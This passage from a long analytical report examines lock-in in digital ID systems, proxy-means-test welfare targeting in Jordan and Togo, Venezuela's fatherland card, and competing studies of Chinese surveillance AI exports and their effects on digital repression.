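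The software that searches for duplicates is a more serious source of lock-in, because MOSIP's free core doesn't include it and governments buy it from specialist companies. Each company's software converts fingerprints into compact codes, called templates, that a rival's software may not be able to read. MOSIP uses standard formats for biometric data, which are meant to let a new supplier create its own templates without enrolling everyone again. Nigeria's project is installing an open-source system but has had to expand its licence for matching software from 100 million records to 250 million.

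On this evidence, MOSIP has reduced lock-in more for the central software than for matching and maintenance. Most of the favourable accounts come from officials who chose MOSIP and were speaking to a trade publication. Sierra Leone has partly tested the claim by trying scanners from several manufacturers in its pilot. But it signed its agreement with MOSIP in January 2023 and was still using the system it wanted to leave when Biometric Update published its report in 2026.

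## Ready-made welfare targeting and the people it misses

A welfare office can use an ID number to establish who a claimant is, but not whether she is poor. To determine that, many governments use a social registry, which records each household's members, home, work and possessions. Several programmes can draw on the same records, so a family need not apply separately for cash, school meals and cheap electricity. Some governments fill the registry by sending surveyors door to door every few years. Others wait for people to apply, then check their answers against vehicle, tax and pension records.

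### How the formula decides

The weights in a proxy means test come from a regression on survey data, often from a few thousand households, which estimates how much each visible trait raises or lowers spending. The welfare agency then applies them to every household in the registry:

predicted spending = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a trait, such as the number of people in the household, or 1 for a solid roof and 0 for any other kind. Each b is the weight on that trait, and b₀ is a starting amount. A household qualifies if its predicted spending is below the cut-off. Agencies often predict the logarithm of spending instead, so that each trait changes predicted spending by a percentage.

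Suppose the poverty line and the cut-off are both $80 per person a month. A widow lives with four children in the solid house her husband built. She still has his van but can't afford fuel. A phone trader whose business is doing well rents a shack with his wife and child.

| | Weight ($) | Widow's family | Trader's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Solid roof | +20 | 20 | 0 |
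| Vehicle | +25 | 25 | 0 |
| Head finished secondary school | +15 | 15 | 0 |
| Each person in the household | −8 | −40 | −24 |
| **Predicted spending per person** | | **110** | **66** |
| Actual spending per person | | 60 | 105 |
| Decision | | Refused | Paid |

A poor widow who gets nothing counts towards the exclusion error, which is the share of poor families left out. A trader who gets paid but isn't poor counts towards the inclusion error, which is the share of recipients who should not have qualified. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor families, the two rates are equal, because each place that goes to a family that isn't poor leaves one poor family out.

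The formula misses the widow even though nobody lied or typed in a wrong number, because it works on averages and most families with a van and a solid roof are better off. If an agency defines "eligible" as "below the cut-off", she is ineligible and her exclusion no longer counts as an error. To measure the error, researchers have to compare the formula's results with what families actually spend.

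### How the method spread

Latin American governments developed much of the method. Chile introduced a standard household form for its social programmes around 1980, Colombia built a national scoring system called SISBEN in the 1990s, and Mexico used household scores to choose families for its Progresa cash transfers from 1997. The World Bank has supported Brazil's Bolsa Família, another programme for poor families, since 2003 (CHRGJ, 2024). However, Brazil chose families mainly by the income they declared.

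The Bank then helped other borrowers build similar systems. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that the number of countries with social registries rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. Eight of the Bank's ten borrowers in the Middle East and North Africa had taken loans to introduce or improve registries and poverty targeting. A new borrower can reuse the statistical method, much of the questionnaire and the database design, and the Bank's staff can help fit the formula. But the borrower needs its own weights, because owning a car indicates a different level of wealth in a farming village than in a capital city.

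Jordan is an example of the loans and the method arriving together. In 2018 and 2019 the World Bank approved two loans worth $2 billion to support economic reforms under International Monetary Fund programmes. The government removed fuel subsidies and raised taxes, which led to protests, and the loans set aside $200 million for social assistance to soften the effect on the poor. Better targeting was central to the plan. The Bank seems to have pushed the method, but governments want it too. According to a 2022 World Bank report quoted by Human Rights Watch, many finance and planning officials see the proxy means test as scientific and as a protection against political favouritism. A minister who is cutting a universal subsidy can also use a list of the poor to decide whom to compensate.

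Governments then had reason to hurry during the pandemic, when they and humanitarian organisations paid assistance to more than 1.5 billion people. Early in the crisis, Jordan paid three months of support to 237,000 households that depended on informal work, and the Bank credited its investment in registries and digital technology for the speed.

### How many poor people the formulas miss

*Targeting the Poorest* (2011), a study by Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde for Australia's aid agency, simulated a proxy means test using household surveys from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The surveys recorded both spending and the traits that the test's formula would use, so the study could count the formula's mistakes. When a programme aimed to cover the poorest 20 per cent of people, it missed between 44 and 55 per cent of them. When it aimed for the poorest 10 per cent, it missed between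 57 and 71 per cent. These errors come from the formula alone and exclude families missed because a surveyor skipped their house or they did not apply.

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tested several versions of the formula on data from nine African countries. They found that the standard version excludes many people who aren't poor, but also many who are. Formulas fitted to predict the spending of poor households generally did better. But even with a budget large enough to end poverty if officials had perfect information, no method they tried cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter.

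The true errors may be larger, because researchers judge the formulas against surveys that contain mistakes of their own. *A very poor means test?*, a paper from the French development economics centre CERDI, estimates that allowing for mistakes in reported spending raises targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent when the aim is to find everyone below $1.25 a day. The mistakes make little difference when the aim is to find the poorest 30 per cent, because they affect families' measured spending more than their ranking.

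### Is rough targeting better than none?

Defenders of targeting can accept all these numbers and still prefer it to a universal payment. If a program has $2,000 a month for 100 families, 20 of them poor, a universal payment gives each family $20, and the poor families receive $400 in total. A program that uses a proxy means test to select 20 families can pay each of them $100. Even if the test misses half the poor families, the ten it finds receive $1,000 in total. Using data from Indonesia and Peru, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken found in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018) that targeting, despite its mistakes, could do substantially more for welfare than a universal payment of the same total cost.

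But the other ten poor families get nothing, when a universal payment would have given them $20 each. The test's advantage also shrinks where poverty is common. If 60 of the 100 families are poor, a universal payment gives them $1,200 in total, while a test that selects 60 families and misses a quarter of the poor gives them $1,500. That may be why the earlier working-paper version of the nine-country study found that a basic income, or a simple score based on age and family size, reduced poverty as much as the formulas did, or nearly as much.

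Critics also reject the assumption of a fixed budget. Voters who receive a benefit have a reason to defend it, so a universal scheme may attract more money over time. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution* (1998) that rich countries that targeted benefits narrowly at the poor reduced inequality less than countries with broader schemes. Later researchers found a weaker link, and evidence from rich democracies may not apply to a government that depends on foreign lenders.

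Most "universal" proposals cover everyone in a category, such as children or people over 65. Officials need only a birth certificate to decide who qualifies, so these schemes miss fewer of the people they are meant to reach. They still exclude poor adults without children who are too young for a pension. Freeland, a social protection consultant, calls the proxy means test "execrable" and asks what will happen to the countries that the Bank persuaded to adopt it.

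### Jordan's cash transfer algorithm

Jordan launched its Takaful programme in 2019, and its National Aid Fund merged the programme into a larger scheme, the Unified Cash Transfer, in 2022. Applicants fill in an online form, and the fund adds data from 37 government agencies. The fund automatically rejects any family that has a car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) in capital. An algorithm then uses 57 indicators to estimate how poor the remaining families are.

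According to *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025), the fund predicts a household's monthly income using a formula it developed with the World Bank and Jordan's statistics department. It then takes the predicted income or the income the household declares, whichever is higher, and divides it by the number of people in the household. Families qualify if the result is below 119.2 dinars, a cut-off the fund chose based on what it could afford.

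Taking the higher of a family's declared income and the formula's estimate helps to catch people who hide income. It also means that a poor family has to appear poor on both measures, so an honest declaration can't correct an overestimate by the formula.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, 45 of whom had applied for support. Many said the form rejected applications if expenses exceeded income. The fund said it allowed a gap of about 20 per cent, because earlier applicants had reported high expenses and no income. Either limit can exclude people who borrow to cover their expenses, as poor people often do. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get the form accepted. One father of four, who had lost his job, entered an income of 300 dinars. For a family of six that is 50 dinars each, which would not by itself have disqualified him under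 the published cut-off, but the same invented income could have hurt a smaller family's application.

Some indicators can also make poor households look wealthier than they are. High electricity use counts as a sign of wealth, yet a 2020 study found that almost three-quarters of low-to-middle-income households surveyed in Amman lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. In the southern village of Burbaita, people need old cars to fetch water. One resident had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name so that the neighbours would look poorer. The fund replied that about a quarter of recipients own cars. Owning an old car therefore doesn't automatically disqualify a family, though it may still count enough to exclude some.

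The clearest injustice comes from the government's choice of whom to count, which a better-fitted formula would not correct. The algorithm counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women can't normally pass their citizenship to their children. "Fatima", whose husband was Egyptian, had four children and a family income of 300 dinars. That was 50 dinars for each of the six family members, but the algorithm counted only Fatima, which made it 300 dinars per person, more than twice the cut-off. The fund rejected her three times without explaining why.

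These interviews show how the system can fail but not how often, because Human Rights Watch did not have a random sample. Some applicants could also only guess why the fund had refused them. The best available figure is from the International Labour Organization, which found that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of people officially classed as poor. Much of that gap was due to limited funding rather than the algorithm. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect ranking would have left most applicants without support.

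The World Bank defended the programme as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective, and later called it a "shining example" in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). Janz and Nimeh's results are more mixed. They compared families just below the cut-off with families just above it, who should be almost equally poor. By February 2024, families who received the money were 37 percentage points more likely to have all their children in school. A broader comparison put the difference at 18.5 points, largely because recorded enrolment fell much further among families who did not receive the money. The heads of recipient households were more likely to work, mostly in irregular jobs, but household income did not rise. If the schooling effect is real, families refused near the cut-off miss a large benefit.

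The records used to decide these cases were also unreliable. In the data from February 2022, the fund paid nearly everyone below the cut-off and hardly anyone above it. It later corrected errors in income and other data, and changed some of its rules retrospectively. In the September 2022 records, being below the cut-off raised a family's chance of payment by only about 36 percentage points. Some families' circumstances had no doubt changed, but the fund must have decided many cases near the cut-off using information or rules that it later revised.

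Human Rights Watch wanted the fund to publish its indicators and weights, but the fund refused, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing. Secrecy can make a score harder to manipulate. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that suspiciously many Colombian households scored just under the cut-off after local officials learned how the score worked. But secrecy did not stop people in Burbaita from moving their cars, and it left Fatima with nothing to appeal against. Janz and Nimeh have since printed the full model in an appendix. The fund was already revising it by the summer of 2024, partly because the weights came from a 2017–2018 survey, which predated the pandemic and a sharp rise in poverty.

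The Bank and the government have kept the approach and extended it. World Bank (2025) describes a new programme that is meant to use an "upgraded" welfare formula to also give 150,000 people health insurance. By January 2026 the Bank had paid out $111 million of the programme's $400 million, and the launch of a new social registry had been delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026). Kenya has similarly used a proxy means test since October 2024 to set what informal workers pay for public health insurance, so workers whose means are overestimated there are charged too much rather than refused help.

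Jordan now reaches more people. Zawya's *Jordan* puts the total for 2025 at 248,912 households, or about 13.5 per cent of the population. The fund's director has since said its budget can meet all the applications it receives, according to Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*. If so, a shortage of places no longer explains why poor families go without aid, and the formula and the eligibility rules matter more.

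Human Rights Watch proposes replacing the scheme with benefits for all children, old people and disabled people. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest version would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, not much more than the fund's whole 2023 budget of 240 million. The cost would rise to just over 2 per cent of national income by 2035. If the new benefits replaced the old ones, many of the poorest families would probably get less than they do now.

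### Togo's use of phone records

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency scheme that paid people through mobile money. People joined by dialling a code on any mobile phone and entering their voter card number. At first the scheme selected informal workers, mainly in and around the capital, by the occupation recorded on the electoral roll. Occupation was little use for choosing recipients in the countryside, where most people farm and most are poor.

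For the rural phase, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of economists. They used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts, then used phone records to choose people within them. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Surveyors first asked a sample of phone users about their living standards. The researchers matched the answers to those people's phone records and trained a machine-learning model to recognise patterns that go with poverty, such as how often people call and how many contacts they have. The model was in effect a proxy means test that used phone records instead of housing features such as the type of roof, and it could estimate the poverty of every other subscriber without a visit.

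The phone model's exclusion errors were 4 to 21 per cent lower than those of the geographic options the government had considered, but 9 to 35 per cent higher than those the team estimated for methods that need a full social registry. These percentages are relative, so if a geographic method missed 60 of every 100 poor people, a method with 21 per cent fewer errors would miss about 47. The result supports using phone data when there is no registry and no time to build one, but not replacing a good registry with phone data. People without a phone or a voter card could not take part. A refused applicant would also find it even harder to challenge a decision based on calling patterns than one based on a wrong entry about a roof.

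The emergency payments have ended, and Togo has been working on a biometric ID and a social registry with support from the World Bank. The same economists later tested whether phone data could also detect changes in people's lives. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023) reports their randomised trial of the rural payments. Surveys showed that recipients had more secure food supplies and better mental health, but estimates from their phone records did not detect the improvement. The World Bank favours "dynamic" registries, which are supposed to move people in and out of programmes as their circumstances change. The trial suggests that a model based on phone data may miss a change such as the loss of a job, even if it can distinguish poorer people from richer ones.

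### Venezuela's fatherland card

A government that lists who needs help also learns who depends on it. Human Rights Watch quotes Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, who warns that Jordan could use applicants' data to punish protesters by withholding support. It documents no case of this, and Jordan passed a data protection law later in 2023. Venezuela's government did link benefits to politics.

President Nicolás Maduro's government began issuing the fatherland card in January 2017, during a severe shortage of food and medicine. The card carries a code that officials scan when people collect subsidised food or other benefits. Angus Berwick of Reuters found in 2018 that the government had hired ZTE to build the card's database and a mobile payment system, as part of a $70 million national security effort. ZTE employees worked inside the state telephone company that ran the database. By 2018, about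 18 million people, more than half the population, had a card.

Employees and screenshots indicated that the database held family details, income, property, medical history and benefits received, as a social registry might. It also held party membership and whether a person had voted. At the presidential election of May 2018, ruling-party workers scanned voters' cards at stalls near polling stations. Maduro had spoken of a prize for those who took part. The system could record that someone had voted, but not for whom. That may still have been enough to put pressure on hungry families, who couldn't be sure what officials knew.

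No one has measured how often officials withheld food for political reasons, and many people without a card may have gone hungry because supplies ran out. But Venezuelans who refused the card were excluded because the government had made enrolment a condition of help, and more accurate data would only have made them easier to identify. The widow, by contrast, lost her benefit because a formula misclassified her, and a better formula or an honest appeal could restore it.

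ZTE said it had no part in collecting or storing citizens' data. Even if that is true, the company supplied the database that let officials see benefits and voting records together. But the Venezuelans who went to China in 2008 to study its card already hoped to control citizens, so the political purpose probably came well before the contract, and ZTE's equipment made that control practical.

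## Does a country's political system predict what it buys?

Two large studies disagree about whether Venezuela's purchase from ZTE reflects a wider tendency for autocracies to buy more surveillance technology than democracies, or at least more of it from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. Carter and Carter found that a country's political system doesn't predict whether it receives Huawei projects, once they allow for its population, income and Chinese aid.

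### How the economists counted deals

Beraja and colleagues studied international sales of facial recognition AI. They began with the 1,300 items in the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index. Software extracted the selling company, the exporting and importing countries, and the year from each text, and a research assistant who checked the texts found that only 313 described a sale.

The team then searched the website of every company in the index and news about those companies, and processed another 15,351 sources the same way. To test the software, they read all 206 Google sources it had rejected and found that it had missed only two deals. Finally, they looked for exports by 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database, so that the results would not depend on which companies Feldstein had noticed.

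The dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, of which 83 bought from China and 57 from the United States. Among the roughly 5 per cent of deals with a known price, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million.

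### Who buys, and from whom

Beraja and colleagues count a country as a strong democracy if it scores at least 7 on the Polity scale. They put all other countries in a single group, which includes both dictatorships and flawed electoral democracies.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
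| From China | 1.6 (9%) | 2.2 (26%) |
| From the United States | 2.4 (13%) | 0.8 (9%) |
| From other countries | 14.2 (78%) | 5.5 (65%) |

Strong democracies in the sample bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as the other countries, partly because they can afford more. The typical strong democracy has an economy about three times as large. Feldstein's 2019 index also gives little evidence that autocracies use this technology more. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) quotes it as finding AI surveillance in 41 per cent of electoral autocracies and the same share of electoral democracies.

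The larger difference is in which countries they buy from. Chinese companies made about 9 per cent of the sales to strong democracies and 26 per cent of the sales to autocracies and weak democracies. Companies from other countries made the other three-quarters or so of the sales to autocracies and weak democracies, so a ban on Chinese exports would not stop most of these sales. The percentages are approximate because the study's averages imply about 190 Chinese deals among the 100 countries, while its text gives 238.

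### Comparing surveillance AI with other goods

Large economies and close neighbours trade more of everything, which could distort a simple comparison. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products, using United Nations trade statistics. For Chinese exports, their regression has this form:

chance of a sale = β₀ + β₁A + β₂S + β₃(A × S) + controls

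A is 1 if the buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and 0 if it is a strong democracy. S is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for any other advanced product. The controls include the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from China. β₁ measures whether autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy Chinese technology in general, and it is almost zero. β₃ measures whether they are especially likely to buy surveillance AI.

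China was 60 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a strong democracy than to sell that country another advanced product. For autocracies and weak democracies, the gap was about 38 points. β₃ is the difference between the two gaps, 0.222, or 22.2 percentage points. The paper calls this "a 22% increase", which is misleading. For example, an increase in the chance of a sale from 40 to 62 per cent is 22 percentage points, but 55 per cent.

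The standard error, which measures how far an estimate may be off by chance, is 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. For American exports the estimate is −1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7. When the economists compared the two exporters directly, China's tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies was 32 points greater than America's, with a standard error of 10, which is good evidence that the two countries' customers differ.

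The study's broader claim, that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", holds only when compared with their imports of other advanced technology. When the economists included every exporter, these states were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import other advanced technology from a given country, but only about 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI.

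The study also provides some evidence that orders from China's police help its companies to export. Compared with other countries and other advanced goods, China was 47 points more likely to export surveillance AI, the largest advantage of any exporter. The economists had earlier found that Chinese firms became more likely to export after winning police contracts, which gave them valuable data such as street-camera video. However, the Chinese government also subsidises AI companies, and the trade figures can't show how much of the advantage comes from police orders.

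### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy this technology to control their citizens, they should buy more of it when people protest. Beraja and colleagues tested this by comparing each country with itself in other years, measuring unrest with GDELT, a database of news events. Among autocracies and weak democracies, when unrest was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year was 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher, depending on the controls. The standard errors were 4.1 to 4.8 points, so the simplest version of the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the others only just reach it.

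They found no rise in deals before unrest, and no similar pattern in strong democracies. Chinese arms sales to autocracies and weak democracies rose in the same years, but Chinese construction and investment did not. These results support a political version of the demand-side view, in which governments order surveillance systems when they feel threatened.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the unrest measure counts sanctions, official investigations and statements of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Yearly figures also can't show whether the unrest came before the contract. Kenya's cancelled tender ran for 20 months, so some contracts signed in a year of unrest must have been under negotiation before that year began, although Kenya's next purchase took only 45 days.

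The economists also report no such link between unrest and imports from the United States. But the American estimates are larger, between 0.110 and 0.236, and with standard errors of about 0.14 or 0.15, they are too uncertain to show whether American sales rise during unrest.

### The link with worsening elections

Beraja and colleagues then looked at whether elections had worsened in 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Their index combines fair competition, media bias, election violence and the treatment of monitors. The index fell more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. For each standard deviation of extra imports, it fell by 0.53 to 0.70, with standard errors of about 0.21. That is a large fall, because the index typically varies by about 0.6 among these countries.

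The economists do not claim that the technology caused the decline. A president determined to stay in power may order cameras, turn away election monitors and send police against the opposition, and the correlation would then appear even if the cameras were useless. The decline was also concentrated in election violence and the treatment of monitors, with no clear link to whether the opposition could compete fairly.

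Two other results make it harder to blame Chinese technology in particular. When the economists looked only at smart city deals, where governments are the explicit buyers, the link was much weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the simplest version of the test, imports from the United States were associated with a decline of 0.67, as large as the decline for Chinese imports, though the estimate was less certain.

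The study also reports that only one of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 other countries. If the purchases were unrelated to the outcome, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

### Who receives Huawei's projects

Carter and Carter used AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Communications, which includes both telephone networks and surveillance equipment, made up 90 per cent of the value. The median project was worth $1.2 million. Indonesia received by far the most, $391 million, of which $300 million was credit that Huawei extended to the state-owned telephone company in 2009. Uzbekistan and Cameroon came next, followed by Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies.

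Democracies received about 55 per cent of the total value, but without Indonesia, most of the rest went to autocracies. Carter and Carter put the autocracies' share of that remainder at nearly 70 per cent, though their totals suggest it is closer to 60 per cent.

Carter and Carter used a regression to predict the value of Huawei's commitments to each country in each year. Countries received more if they had larger populations, lower income per person or more Chinese aid. Autocracies did not receive more once the regression included other characteristics, although they seemed to in a simple comparison. Coup attempts and natural resources made no difference either. These results are consistent with Huawei selling affordable networks in large, poor markets, whoever governs them. Carter and Carter also estimate that the projects' effects on repression do depend on the political system.

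### Why the two studies disagree

| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Mainly facial recognition AI | All Huawei projects, mostly communications |
| Period | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| What they predict | Whether China made any sale | Value of Huawei's commitments each year |
| Measure of political system | Polity score below 7 | V-Dem's electoral democracy index |
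| Main economic controls | Total size of the economy | Population and income per person |
| Link with autocracy | 22 points more likely to buy | None once controls are included |
| Link with Chinese aid | None found | More aid, more projects |

Carter and Carter suggest that the product explains the difference. Almost every government wants a better telephone network, while face recognition is especially useful to one that wants to identify protesters. This is plausible, but a third dataset suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Greitens counted Chinese police platforms, which are much closer to face recognition than to telephone networks, and found "relatively little correlation" with democracy. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia. Her report doesn't include the regressions, so readers can't check whether she used different controls.

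The period may matter too, because more than half of the deals in Beraja and colleagues' study date from 2018 or later, after Carter and Carter's data end. When Beraja and colleagues dropped the later deals, to check whether American companies' sales bans explained their results, the Chinese estimate fell from 22.2 to 16.6 points, with a standard error of 9.9. Autocracies' preference for Chinese suppliers may therefore have grown over time. But the Chinese results in that test are identical, to the last digit, to those in another test, which used only deals from Feldstein's sources. Unless the two samples happen to contain the same Chinese deals, one set of results was probably copied by mistake.

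The controls are probably a more important reason for the disagreement. Beraja and colleagues control for the total size of a country's economy but not for income per person. In 2021 Bangladesh and Denmark had economies of similar size, but Bangladesh had almost 30 times as many people, so it had far more reason to look for the cheapest supplier. Poor countries are less likely to be strong democracies, so some of the apparent effect of autocracy may be an effect of poverty.

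The economists' appendix supports this suspicion. They repeated the analysis with 167 other national characteristics, one at a time, in place of the political system. Countries with above-median populations were 21.5 points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other goods, and those with above-median national income per person were 24.2 points less likely. Both differences are about as large as the 22.2 points for autocracy. But the economists didn't test population, income and autocracy together, so we can't tell which would still matter if they had.

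CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) also found that income predicted adoption about as well as political freedom did. It identified 73 safe city agreements in 52 countries. About 71 per cent were in middle-income countries, and 71 per cent were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". Only 27 per cent were in "not free" countries, which made up about a quarter of the world's countries at the time. "Partly free" countries were therefore overrepresented among Huawei's partners, but "not free" countries hardly were.

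Carter and Carter's controls could have the opposite fault. If China gave more aid to autocracies and the aid led to Huawei projects, comparing countries with equal aid would hide part of the effect of autocracy. But Carter and Carter cite research that found no systematic preference for autocracies in Chinese development finance, so this problem may be small.

The studies probably disagree about aid because they found their cases in different ways. AidData looks for projects with Chinese finance, so a country that borrows little from China is less likely to appear in its records. Carter and Carter also measure aid in the same year as the Huawei project. If the aid total includes the loan for that project, the loan itself creates part of the link. Beraja and colleagues count a sale whether or not a Chinese lender was involved, so they would include a purchase like Kenya's in 2014, when Safaricom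 provided the credit and Huawei the equipment. They found almost no link with total aid, but a weak positive link with a narrower measure of Chinese financing.

### How reliable are the data?

Both studies can count only disclosed projects. Beraja and colleagues show that companies do publicise sales to autocracies, citing an American announcement from Kuwait and a Chinese one from Saudi Arabia. They also repeated several comparisons without the United States, in case American companies hide embarrassing sales, and got similar results. But this check doesn't help if Chinese sales are more likely to be disclosed in some countries than in others. The true link with autocracy is stronger than 22 points if autocracies keep more of their Chinese contracts secret, and weaker if Chinese companies began publicising fewer sales in democracies after Huawei became controversial there.

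The deals also include sales between private companies. The economists argue that many of these are subcontracts for governments, but a shopping centre that installs face recognition is not evidence of what its government wants. Governments are the buyers in smart city deals, so those results are a useful check. Among these deals, the Chinese tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies was 24.3 points, about the same as in the full data. The link with unrest was weaker, at 4.0 to 5.6 points. Private sales therefore don't seem to explain the difference between political systems, but they may account for some of the apparent response to unrest.

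The other study's main weakness is that it uses Huawei to represent all Chinese suppliers. Carter and Carter chose Huawei because it was the only Chinese telecommunications company whose contracts AidData had coded. They argue that Huawei is much larger than its rivals and often builds their products into its own systems. By 2019 its safe city systems were in 700 cities, compared with 160 for ZTE. But ZTE's contract in Nigeria was worth $470 million, more than all the recorded Huawei projects in Indonesia, the largest recipient. A few missing contracts of that size could change the totals for autocracies and democracies. The data also omit Hikvision's direct camera sales, which are closer to what the economists studied.

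### Digital ID, welfare systems and better evidence

Neither study tests whether political systems predict the adoption of digital ID or social registries. Carter and Carter describe Venezuela's fatherland card, but it isn't one of their Huawei projects because ZTE helped to build it. The World Bank and MOSIP publish counts of the countries they work with, but these counts include no comparison with similar countries that chose not to adopt. A fair test would also need to compare countries with equal access to loans. The World Bank's fund for poorer countries lends according to income, and poorer countries are less often strong democracies, so autocracies could appear keener on digital ID only because more of them qualify for the loans.

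The easiest next step for research on surveillance would be for each team to use the other's methods. The economists could add population and income per person to their regression and see how much of the 22 points remains. Carter and Carter have published their data, so anyone could separate out the telephone networks and test whether autocracies receive more of the camera and police projects. Newer project lists are more detailed but often leave out the countries that did not buy. The Institute of Development Studies' 2026 survey, for example, records both equipment and Chinese credit lines, as the South China Morning Post reports, but all 11 countries it covers are buyers.

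Tender records would be better still, because they also show the offers that governments turned down. Kenya's court papers show these for one tender, but all the bidders were Chinese. With similar records from many tenders that had both Chinese and Western bidders, researchers could compare governments that faced similar prices and loan terms. If autocracies chose the Chinese bid more often even then, poverty and cheap credit could not explain the difference.

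## What happens after installation: repression, crime and idle equipment

Carter and Carter also estimated what governments do after they receive Huawei's technology. They call their evidence "plausibly causal" because their method tries to separate the technology's effect from other reasons a government might have become more repressive. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, did not claim that Chinese surveillance AI caused elections to worsen.

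### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The study uses V-Dem's expert scores for four kinds of digital repression: filtering political websites, shutting down the internet, monitoring politics on social media, and arresting people for what they post. Higher scores mean more repression.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because digital repression was rising in many countries that bought nothing from Huawei. Comparing buyers with non-buyers has a different problem, since buyers tend to be poorer and more populous. Carter and Carter therefore used a method called generalised synthetic control, which estimates how each buyer's score would have developed without Huawei. In simplified form, the model is:

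score of country i in year t = controls + λᵢfₜ + error

Here fₜ stands for changes that affect many countries in the same year, such as the spread of smartphones, and λᵢ for how strongly country i responds to them. The controls include protests, coups, elections and income. The model estimates the shared changes from countries with no recorded Huawei project. It then estimates each buyer's response, λᵢ, from at least five years of data before the purchase, and projects that country's score forward. If the projected filtering score is 0.6 and the experts' score is 1.0, the estimated effect for that country and year is 0.4. The published figure is an average of these differences.

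Carter and Carter compared autocracies only with other autocracies, and democracies only with other democracies. They also repeated the analysis for five project sizes. Forty countries received a project worth at least $250,000, but only 19 received one worth at least $10 million.

### Effects in autocracies and democracies

The table shows the estimates for projects worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

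| Change in score | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

All four kinds of repression increased in autocracies. The scores have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compare each effect with the average gap between autocracies and democracies. For filtering, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22. The effect of 0.399 is about 18 per cent of that gap, though allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 26 per cent.

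The filtering effect rises steadily with the size of the purchase, from 0.279 (13 per cent of the gap) for projects of at least $250,000 to 0.481 (22 per cent) for those of at least $10 million. We would expect this if the equipment mattered, but the groups overlap and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty.

Carter and Carter summarise the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring as 20 to 25 per cent of the gap. That looks a little high for filtering, which reaches 20 per cent only for the largest projects. It may also be high for monitoring, because they put the effect after ten years at just under 20 per cent and say that effects are generally larger after ten years than on average. Their other ten-year figures are nearly 25 per cent for filtering, 35 per cent for shutdowns and 11 per cent for arrests. Only countries that bought early can contribute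 to the ten-year figures.

The results for democracies are less reassuring than the article's summary, which reports no "clear or consistent" effect and puts the changes at just 3 per cent of the gap. The filtering estimate is positive at all five project sizes. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for projects of at least $250,000, and at the weaker 10 per cent level for three of the others. These estimates are between 3.5 and 6 per cent of the gap, so the effect is small but may not be zero.

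The result for social media monitoring is more worrying. The estimate for democracies is about half that for autocracies, but both are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that Huawei's technology affects filtering and shutdowns differently in democracies and autocracies, but much weaker evidence that democracies avoid using it to monitor social media.

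### Which checks seem to protect democracies

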